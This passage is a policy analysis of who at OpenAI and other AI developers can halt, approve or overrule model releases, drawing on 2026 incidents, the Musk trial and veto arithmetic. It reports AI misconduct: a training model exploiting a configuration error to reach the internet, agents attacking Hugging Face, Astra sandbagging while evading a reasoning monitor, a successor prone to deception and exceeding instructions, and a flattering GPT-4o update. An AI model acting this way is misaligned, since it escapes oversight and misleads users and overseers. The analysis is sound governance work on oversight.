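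OpenAI soon had a real weekend case. On Sunday, 20 September 2026, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

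The first 18 minutes went far better than June and July, and nobody had to find the chief executive to start the review. The delegated power clearly covers stopping the run that caused the alert. Stopping all the leading models for 11 days is a very different decision, and it is not public whether the paged staff could order that too or had to take it to an executive.

### A chief executive with a stake in the launch

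The framework's decision rules never require a decision-maker to step aside. A chief executive with a personal interest in a launch could designate someone else to decide, but that person would normally be a subordinate who knows what the chief executive wants.

A rule on stepping aside would have to define carefully which interests disqualify a decision-maker. Most executives own shares or expect to, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. If owning shares disqualified people, hardly anyone in management could approve a model. A more workable rule would apply only to unusual stakes, such as a bonus tied to the launch date or a private investment in a customer that is waiting for the model.

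Delaware's specific rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern deals between a company and its own directors, officers or controlling shareholders, and an ordinary product launch isn't one. The chief executive still has a general duty of loyalty and must act in the company's interest, but that duty doesn't determine who should decide in the chief executive's place.

OpenAI has accepted a stricter standard. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure in 2025, it agreed that directors would consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders, in safety and security decisions. It also agreed to have conflict-of-interest policies. Not For Private Gain regards the limit on what directors may consider as the most important concession in the agreements. But that limit covers only the reasons for a decision, so someone with a conflict of interest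 could still make it.

The obvious substitute is the SSC, whose members sit on the foundation's board. But as of September, all the foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. The agreements required a second foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, which was completed in late October 2025, and OpenAI had not yet named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. Not For Private Gain says this may create conflicts of interest. The customer relationship makes them less convincing as replacements for a conflicted chief executive, although it doesn't show how either would vote, since a customer might want a model sooner or might want it safer.

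### A committee that cannot decide

Without a decision, a model awaiting launch stays unreleased and a test already running continues, as happened after the on-call staff gave their advice on 27 June. The framework sets no default for either case and no deadline after which the question passes to someone else.

When the SAG is divided, its chair can decide. OpenAI has published no equivalent rule for the SSC. Under Delaware's default rule, a committee acts by a majority of the members present, so a tied motion fails. A tie would therefore block a launch that needs the committee's approval, but allow one that goes ahead unless the committee objects.

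Not For Private Gain reads the restructuring agreements as giving the SSC an approval right over actions related to safety and security. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract language that defines this right, or the written consent in which the foundation's board set out the committee's authority. So outsiders can't tell how a tie would be resolved, or whether the two sides would agree that the launch needed a vote.

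Courts offer little help with a launch decision that may take days, because a lawsuit takes months or years. Delaware judges can appoint a custodian for a company whose board is deadlocked, and directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings can be personally liable. A Delaware court extended the duty of oversight to officers in 2023. These remedies might still make executives more careful.

### Who decided about Astra

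OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best public test of these rules, because the company had to stop, restart and release within a few weeks. The table draws on OpenAI's August announcements, system card and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What OpenAI has published about who made it |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident; exact dates unpublished | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release | Names no person or body |
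| 6–7 August | Conclude that Astra might be Critical, and pause work on it that fell short of stricter security rules | Names no person or body |
| Announced 18 August | Keep the largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | Names no person or body, though executives explained the decision |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | Names no person or body |
| Announced 1 September | Rate Astra as Critical and judge its safeguards sufficient for release | Names no person or body; the framework gives both assessments to the SAG |
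| 3 September | Release Astra | Cites the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" |

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the two-week pause, and describes it as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company had also stopped some other research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, then decided for each workload whether it could resume.

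Explaining the slowdown, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president, as saying that staff could not proceed with their workloads until those met the new requirements, however long it took. Her statement sets a condition for restarting but does not identify who decides whether it has been met. The public accounts are consistent with an ordinary decision by Altman, a decision by a designee, or an order from the board.

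The finding that led to the Astra slowdown may have mattered more than who acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. If so, the real decision was to conclude that a Critical level could not be ruled out, and the SAG would normally make that decision.

It is harder to tell whether the restart followed the framework. OpenAI had been holding back the run for future versions of Astra, and restarted it four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the missing Critical standard by 28 August, since it put new requirements in place before restarting the run and the halt clause doesn't require it to publish the standard. That is a fair reading of the clause. But OpenAI had planned to update the framework itself, and the SAG reviews changes to the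 framework. Requirements written outside the framework might not have gone through that review. It is also not public whether the people who set the requirements decided that the run met them.

The Critical rating also involved judgment. In a test supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra took 29 hours to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI chose the higher rating despite the mixed evidence and released the model two days after announcing it.

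By then OpenAI knew of at least one serious weakness in Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told the models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts and fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI stressed that testers had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. Somebody weighed those points and accepted the remaining risk, but the published record doesn't identify that person, because "leadership" can mean the chief executive or a designee.

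On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not quite met the company's safety bar (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception and to exceeding its instructions. If Jain made the decision as Altman's designee, this would be a clear case of delegation, but OpenAI hasn't said that she did. Jackson praises the result but objects to a private company making such decisions alone.

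OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force, although OpenAI has added safety cases, stage reviews and new monitoring around it.

### Whether stopping should need less authority

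OpenAI's newest controls make it easier to stop a model than to start one. On 9 November, the company announced Control Room, a system that manages its research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. A researcher or an automated monitor can stop a job by sending an instruction, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

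The argument for this difference has four premises.

1. A mistaken stop is usually easier to undo than a mistaken go-ahead. A developer can resume a paused run from a saved copy, but it cannot recall published parameters or undo a break-in at another company.
2. The people who notice a danger first are often junior to those who can approve a launch. The team that saw the message board in late May and the on-call staff of 27 June are examples.
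3. Harm can grow while those people look for someone senior. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in a single weekend.
4. A short stop leaves the decision open. The chief executive can lift it on Monday.

Staff should therefore be able to order a short stop on less evidence, and with less seniority, than a start or restart requires. A stop is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm a stop would prevent and *C* is the cost of stopping. If a stop costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of real danger is above 2%, so anyone who wants to continue should be at least 98% sure that the alarm is false. This calculation doesn't settle who should decide, which depends on who sees the danger first and how fast it grows.

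With a 2% threshold, as many as 49 out of 50 stops could be false alarms, and staff might start to dismiss alerts without reading them. Control Room also refuses every request if the system itself fails, so work can stop without an alarm. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it stops jobs or how many of those stops were mistaken. Without those figures, it is hard to know whether the threshold is too low.

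The best answer to this objection is to make restarts easy. If every restart needs an executive's approval, each false alarm becomes disruptive and engineers will hesitate to stop anything. Instead, a second engineer could approve a restart after showing that the alarm was false, while restarts after a confirmed breach would go to a senior executive. OpenAI plans to clarify who may approve a restoration and could make this distinction when it does.

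Delay also has drawbacks. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its new security work, and a rival may not stop at the same time. Days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. These are strong reasons against letting junior staff halt a company's research indefinitely, but the argument for giving them the power to stop work supports only a short halt. An 11-day halt to all the most capable models is itself a major decision, so the power to order one should pass to more senior decision-makers within hours or, at most, a few days.

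Losing defensive uses is a more serious problem, because it can undermine the first premise. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair them before an attacker arrives, and withdrawing it at the wrong moment could cause irreversible harm. OpenAI argues that defenders should benefit from such models before attackers do. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, also spoke of preparing for similar advances outside the company.

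Developers can reduce this loss by widening access in steps. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced security functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Pausing a research run also leaves existing models available to the people who rely on them. The case for letting a junior employee or a monitor stop work is therefore strongest in research, where OpenAI has installed Control Room. A junior employee who wants to withdraw a model that hospitals or banks already use for their defence should first have to reach someone who can weigh what those users would lose.

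## When management decides against or without its safety advisers

An emergency stop only postpones the release decision. An executive must eventually decide whether to release the model, and the company's safety advisers may have recommended against it. The company's rules determine whether their objection delays the launch. At OpenAI, the chief executive can decide without waiting for the advisers' opinion.

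### Veto, delay and advice

In the invented case, the advisory body wants two more weeks of tests and the chief executive wants to launch on Thursday. If the advisers have a binding veto, the launch cannot go ahead until they consent or a higher body, such as the board, overrules them. A delaying veto lets them hold the launch for a fixed period, perhaps the two weeks they asked for, after which the chief executive may go ahead even if they still object. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills in this way for about a year. If the advisers can only make recommendations, the chief executive can reject their request and launch on Thursday.

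Safety advisers have more influence if the chief executive must hear their advice before deciding. They can then delay a launch by taking their time, which gives them an informal veto even if they have no formal one. They lose this power if the chief executive may decide without hearing them.

A power to delay a release can also amount to a binding veto. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. The announcement set no time limit, so the committee could block a release indefinitely if it also judges when a concern has been addressed. But the SSC is made up of directors who oversee management, and the advisers inside the company have much less power.

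### OpenAI's rule against a filibuster

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the SAG cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. Leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", so the group cannot prevent a launch by failing to meet, asking for one more study or leaving a report unanswered.

OpenAI's leadership may decide without the SAG at any time and for any reason, including when the SAG is ready to answer and leadership expects the answer to be no. This rule is much broader than the problem it addresses. OpenAI is reasonably worried that some decisions cannot wait for a committee, and that an advisory body able to stall indefinitely would have a veto nobody meant to give it. But it could have given the SAG a week to respond and let leadership go ahead if it heard nothing.

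OpenAI's framework promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether the company has done so. But leadership may reject the SAG's recommendation. If the SAG finds the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive disagrees and launches the model, the framework supports two readings of whether OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI could say that it did, because the chief executive, who makes all final decisions, judged the risks to be low enough. A critic could say that the company had promised a fact about the safeguards, which the chief executive's opinion can't change.

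The SAG itself rules on ambiguous models and approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the capability thresholds. These powers affect which releases the SAG reviews and what it tests them against. But its members depend on leadership for reappointment each year, and the framework doesn't protect them from early removal. A member who objects to a launch may later need approval to stay on from the executive who decided on that launch.

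Other developers also leave the final decision with senior management, though their rules differ. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision after receiving a recommendation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model that has reached a critical capability level can be generally released. This is closer to requiring consent, but outsiders can't tell how independent the body is from the executives who want the launch. Until February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together made the decision on its capability reports. If both had to agree, the RSO effectively had a veto.

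Anthropic's current policy contains one clear veto, held by two bodies above management. The board and the LTBT must both approve any report that relies on comparing a model's risk with the risk from other developers. None of the developers discussed here gives its in-house advisers an explicit, general power to stop a launch.

### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI once accepted a stronger check than the SAG. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), a statement for the first international AI safety summit, described a Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its main investor. The board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models" above a certain level of capability, which on paper is a binding veto. It had no say over training. GPT-4 was the first model above that level, and OpenAI said it would use the lessons of the board's review in designing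 the Preparedness Framework. The framework appeared two months later and gave the new internal group only an advisory role.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's safety and policy research from 2021 to 2024, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell said that the model did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful.

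When a former OpenAI employee described the India test to The New York Times in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman first said the test had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft then corrected this, confirming that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the board approved it later.

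The two sides therefore agree on the main point, that users in India received answers from the model before the review, which is a bypass in this report's terms. The later approval suggests that the test was fairly safe, but by then a refusal by the board could not have kept the model from those users. Microsoft may have thought that a small trial did not count as a deployment. If so, the case resembles the invented one in which a product team labels its model a minor update.

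The board formally had a veto, but Microsoft was able to launch the test without the board's approval because it had a copy of the model and a search engine to run it on. To stop the test, the board would have had to learn of it and then persuade Microsoft to end it.

OpenAI's directors also knew too little. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman did not tell them about the India test. It also says that at a meeting in the winter of 2022, he told them the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later learned that the board had approved only one of them. TechCrunch counts the India test among the red flags that led the directors to remove Altman briefly in November 2023.

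### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

The second dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The dispute reached court because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable purpose. The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, gave the most detailed account in a recorded deposition. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new GPT model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's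 "were not the same thing". To be safe, she sent the model to the Deployment Safety Board.

Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it didn't need one, according to the Piedmont Exedra. If this is the model Murati described, the two accounts conflict, because she said it went through the board. Tasha McCauley, a director until the end of 2023, testified that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* links that claim to a launch in India, which seems to combine two incidents that the other accounts treat as separate.

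Molo listed four former colleagues, including Murati and McCauley, who had testified under oath that Altman had lied or misled people. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, and he described the conflict with the old board as miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He also told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the directors.

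Murati's version deserves the most weight. She spoke to both men at the time, while McCauley, as an outside director, presumably heard about the matter from others. Molo was arguing a case and asked an expert witness to assume his version was true. Murati now runs a competitor of OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, but her account doesn't favor the company's critics either, since she says the review took place.

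On that account, a second executive prevented an attempted or mistaken bypass of GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. Altman may have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon and passed on the error in good faith. Even so, the procedure was weak, because one executive's report of what the lawyers had concluded was nearly enough to cancel a safety review. The review went ahead because Murati checked.

The 2025 framework solves part of this problem, because the SAG now decides whether an ambiguous model needs a review, even if there is a legal opinion on the question. But under the no-filibuster rule, a chief executive in a hurry can decide without the SAG and no longer has to claim that the model is exempt. The tests and the Capabilities Report would still be compulsory, and the chief executive would at least be openly responsible for the decision.

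David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, argued that a board cannot accept what Molo described even if the model turned out to be safe. A harmless result does not show that skipping the review was a good decision. If only one model in 50 has a severe flaw, a company could skip every review for years and launch faster without seeing any harm.

### What the verdict left open

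On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict settled Musk's claims in that court on the question of timing. The jury did not decide whether Altman misreported the legal advice, whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, or whether Microsoft broke its agreement with OpenAI in India. A win for Musk would not necessarily have answered these questions, because his claims concerned the charity and its money. The safety reviews came up as evidence of how Altman ran the company.

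The defence also called Zico Kolter, the chair of the SSC, who testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so his testimony is about the later company and doesn't contradict Murati's account of 2023. Campbell conceded under questioning that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

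### Testers who thought a model felt wrong

Management can also weaken safety advice without rejecting it, by setting the launch date before the advice is given. In 2024 the Sun Journal carried a report that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush a new testing protocol for GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The report cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

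An update to the same model a year later is a clearer case of management going ahead despite a warning. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. It praised bad ideas, confirmed people's doubts and encouraged angry or impulsive behaviour. Three days later the company began to withdraw it.

OpenAI described the decision in a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could confirm or refute this. The company chose to launch on the basis of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

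OpenAI's good trial results were weaker evidence than they looked. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a trial that measures whether users like a model would probably come out well for either an excellent model or a merely flattering one. The testers' impression was imprecise, but it was the only evidence in the review that bore directly on the flaw.

This was an override in a fairly loose sense, since the testers were not a formal advisory body and OpenAI doesn't report that they recommended against the launch. The SAG had little reason to be involved, so a veto would have made no difference. The framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it covers small updates only if they turn out to be unexpectedly capable. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had also moved persuasion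 risks out of the framework.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. The promise changes the standard of evidence but leaves open who applies it when a tester and a product manager disagree.

### Meta's chatbots and teenagers

A more serious dispute at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became public in January 2026 through internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a child-safety lawsuit. Reuters reported that Meta's safety staff had objected in early 2024 to chatbots that could hold romantic or sexual conversations with minors. In one message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls to switch the chatbots off, but that the AI product's managers had refused and said the decision was chief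 executive Mark Zuckerberg's. The state alleges that Zuckerberg rejected the safety staff's recommendations.

Meta replied that the attorney general had cherry-picked the documents to give an inaccurate picture. It said even this selection showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create romantic characters under 18. Shortly before the documents came out, Meta had announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

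The two accounts may describe the same decision with different emphasis. Zuckerberg could have forbidden explicit conversations with younger teenagers and still rejected parental controls. The weak point in the state's evidence is that the important passages are employees' reports of what Zuckerberg wanted. If those reports are accurate, this was an override in the strict sense, because safety staff made a specific recommendation and someone with the authority to reject it did so.

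The Meta case also differs from the GPT-4o update in what the advisers knew. OpenAI's testers had an impression they could not explain. Meta's staff had identified the harm, the people at risk and a remedy, so better tests would not have resolved their disagreement with management over what the product should be.

### A model held back

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI decided on safety grounds not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished successor to its best model. No outside body is known to have forced the decision, so management can evidently take a safety finding seriously without anyone having a veto.

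If the SAG recommended holding the model back while product managers pressed for a launch, its advice prevailed over their opposition. If everyone agreed, the decision doesn't show whose view would have prevailed in a dispute. OpenAI hasn't published the SAG's recommendation or disclosed any disagreement.

Circumstances also made the delay easier. OpenAI had released Astra less than a month earlier, so customers already had a powerful new model and the delay probably cost the company less than it would have in a year with no launch. The Hugging Face break-in had happened two months before, and another failure of the same type would have been very hard to explain. A better test would be a decision to hold back a model that rivals have already matched, in a quarter when the company badly needs the revenue.

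### What a warning is worth

An example with assumed numbers shows when an override makes sense. Suppose that 2% of new models have a severe flaw, and that the advisers flag 80% of the flawed models and mistakenly flag 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, they would flag 16 of the 20 flawed models and 98 of the 980 sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
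| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 flagged models, 16 have the flaw. The chance that a flagged model is flawed is therefore

0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14%.

The advisers' warnings are informative even though about six in seven are false alarms. A warning raises the chance of a severe flaw from 2% to 14%, and without one the chance falls to less than half a percent. An executive who looks only at the false alarms might conclude that the advisers are usually wrong.

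The remaining step is the same comparison as for an emergency stop. Let *C* be the cost of delaying the model until the flaw is fixed or ruled out, and *H* the average harm from releasing a flawed model. Overriding the warning is worthwhile only if 0.14 × *H* is less than *C*, so the average harm must be less than about seven times the cost of the delay. If a delay costs $100 million, the average harm must be below roughly $710 million.

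An override could have been defensible on these numbers for the flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI could withdraw the model within days. But if a flawed model has a one-in-100 chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, the average harm is $2 billion, 20 times the cost of the delay. The executive should then follow the advisers, even though they are probably wrong about this model.

Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public would bear the rest. An executive who counts only the company's losses will override unless the total harm exceeds about 71 times the cost of the delay. If the harm is between seven and 71 times that cost, overriding benefits the company but leaves society as a whole worse off.

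A delaying veto also gives the advisers time to test the model again. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, a model that fails both has a 57% chance of being flawed, and one that fails the first but passes the second has a 3.5% chance. After a few weeks, a warning that an executive could reasonably have doubted would either be more likely right than wrong or be largely dispelled. In practice, the second test would make some of the same mistakes as the first, so the gain would be smaller.

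### The case for a binding veto

The argument for letting advisers block a release can be set out as follows.

1. A warning from competent advisers makes a severe flaw much more likely than it seemed before.
2. Executives feel most of the cost of a delay but only part of the harm from a bad release, so they will override too many warnings.
3. Nobody else can reliably correct a bad override before the harm happens.
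4. When the possible harm is severe, wrongly blocking a model costs much less than wrongly releasing one.
5. For severe risks, therefore, advisers should be able to block a release, and the executives who want it should not be able to overrule them.

Warnings carry information, but a defender of management can reply that executives have information too. They may know that a particular tester always worries, or that engineers fixed the problem yesterday. If they can spot half of the false alarms in the example but wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real warnings, across 1,000 models they would avoid 53 delays and release four flawed models that a veto would have stopped. In that case, their discretion is better than a veto as long as the harm from releasing a flawed model is less than about 13 times the harm from a delay. The objection is therefore a good reason to let executives make ordinary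 product decisions, but a poor reason to let them overrule warnings about the disasters that safety frameworks address.

One objection to the claim that executives are biased is that a disaster would also ruin the company. GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this fear has some effect, but a company cannot lose more than it has. KTVU put OpenAI's value at $852 billion during the trial, and the worst cases in OpenAI's framework involve millions of deaths. Beyond a certain size, further harm doesn't add to the shareholders' losses. Individual executives may still care a great deal about that harm, but a procedure shouldn't depend on who holds the job.

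The premise that nobody else will correct a bad override is the easiest to dispute, because directors can reverse the chief executive. But they can do this only if they hear about the override in time, and the old OpenAI board did not hear about India from Altman. McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence that the information they received allowed them to make informed decisions. Advisers could also resign and go public. In 2022 nine members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced a plan for Taser-armed drones in schools. A majority of the board had recently voted against even a limited police trial of such drones. Axon paused the project. The drones were still only planned, however, and a protest would come too late if a model's parameters were already public.

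A wrongful block has the same drawbacks as a long emergency stop, including lost defensive uses and ground lost to rivals. These drawbacks can be large and belong in *C*. They weaken the case for an open-ended veto more than the case for a veto that a higher body can lift.

The veto could also make the advice less informative, even if all the premises hold. Advisers who share the blame for every disaster but get no credit for a launch may start to flag anything doubtful. If their false alarms in the example rose from 10% to 30% of sound models, a warning would mean only a 5% chance of a flaw. Management would then do better to override the warning unless releasing a flawed model would do more than about 19 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. Restricting the veto to severe risks helps, and so would publishing how often the advisers' warnings turn out to be right.

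Executives may also respond to a veto by choosing milder advisers. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier treat whether a board's decisions should bind the company as one of several design choices, alongside its responsibilities, legal structure, membership and resources. These choices affect one another. If OpenAI gave the SAG a binding veto and changed nothing else, leadership would still choose the members and might never face a refusal. A veto works only if the chief executive can't replace the members and they have enough staff and access to find flaws.

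The India test also shows that a veto has to be part of the launch process, so that the model cannot reach users until the advisers have signed off. OpenAI has built something similar for research, where Control Room will not start certain jobs without an approved safety case. A release system could require the SAG's approval in the same way, and that requirement should cover small trials as well as public launches.

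The hardest objection to giving safety advisers a veto is that they could cost the company billions and answer to nobody, whereas the chief executive answers to the directors, who answer for the company in law. The best reply is to let the board overrule the advisers, but not let the chief executive do so alone. If the advisers refused a launch, an executive who still wanted it would have to persuade the directors. The advisers would have a few days to respond, so that they could not block a launch by staying silent. This power is weaker than a true veto, but in each case where a chief executive could otherwise have settled the matter alone, a refusal would have sent it to the board.

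It still relies on directors who are willing to say no, which McCauley had seen a board try to do. She told the court that it was "very suboptimal" for such decisions to depend on one chief executive when the public good is at stake. But she concluded from OpenAI's failures that stronger government regulation was needed.

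## When a board or trust reverses management

Once a chief executive has overruled the safety advisers, only a body above the chief executive can change the decision from inside the company. In the invented case, the board committee hears on Wednesday that the advisers want two more weeks of testing and that the chief executive plans to launch on Thursday. The committee's options depend on which powers it holds.

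A committee with only a right to be informed can read the test results and ask questions, but it can't stop the launch. If it can also demand more evidence, it can order a second round of tests, though management doesn't have to wait for them. If it can delay the launch, it can postpone it by, for example, two weeks. A committee with the power to reverse decisions can cancel the chief executive's approval or have the model withdrawn after release. If the launch needs the committee's approval in advance, the model can't be released until the members agree. A board that can remove the chief executive can appoint a replacement who may decide differently.

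Advance approval and reversal lead to different results only when directors are short of time or uninformed. Suppose a committee reverses a bad launch only if its members hear of it, have time to study it, understand the evidence, are independent enough to object, and have a remedy they are willing to use. If each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the committee stops 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of bad launches. If the launch needs the committee's approval, members who have heard nothing or had no time can withhold consent, so only the last three conditions matter and the committee stops 0.8³, or about 51%. This gain disappears if busy members sign whatever management sends them, or if someone can launch without asking, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India.

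### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in 2024 as an advisory body to the company's board, with Sam Altman among its members. It spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety and security processes and made recommendations. That September, OpenAI made it an oversight committee, as announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

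Management would brief the SSC on the safety tests for each major release. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay them. The wording did not make clear whether the committee could delay a launch if the rest of the board disagreed.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California settled much of this in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The restructuring put the business into a new company, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The SSC stayed with the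 foundation.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest published terms for reversing management. The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit one. The committee therefore doesn't have to show that management broke the Preparedness Framework or misread a test. In the invented case, it could stop a model that scored 30%, far below the limit, because a member distrusted the test.

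The "effective approval right" of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) over safety and security rests on an unpublished contract. The right is meant to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, which OpenAI hasn't described either. If the right covers every major launch, management needs the committee's consent each time. If it covers only the safety process in general, the committee has to notice a problem and intervene. TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, which fits the first reading.

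In an interview published as The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* (2025), Kolter said that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements largely confirmed authority it already had. A request is weaker than the memorandum's power to "require", but the difference would matter only if management refused a request, and no such refusal is public. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025), a public broadcaster in San Diego, that the deal is meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

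OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority, but the attorney general has no veto. A San Francisco court hears disputes over the agreement, and neither side can end it alone. The foundation's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will survive its planned sale of shares to the public.

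Both states have started to use their wider powers. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about a year after approving the restructuring, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, names both the company and the foundation that oversees it as defendants and refers to them together as "OpenAI". The complaint's cover cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, and a court could rule on those claims without deciding whether the SSC did its job.

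### The delays Kolter described

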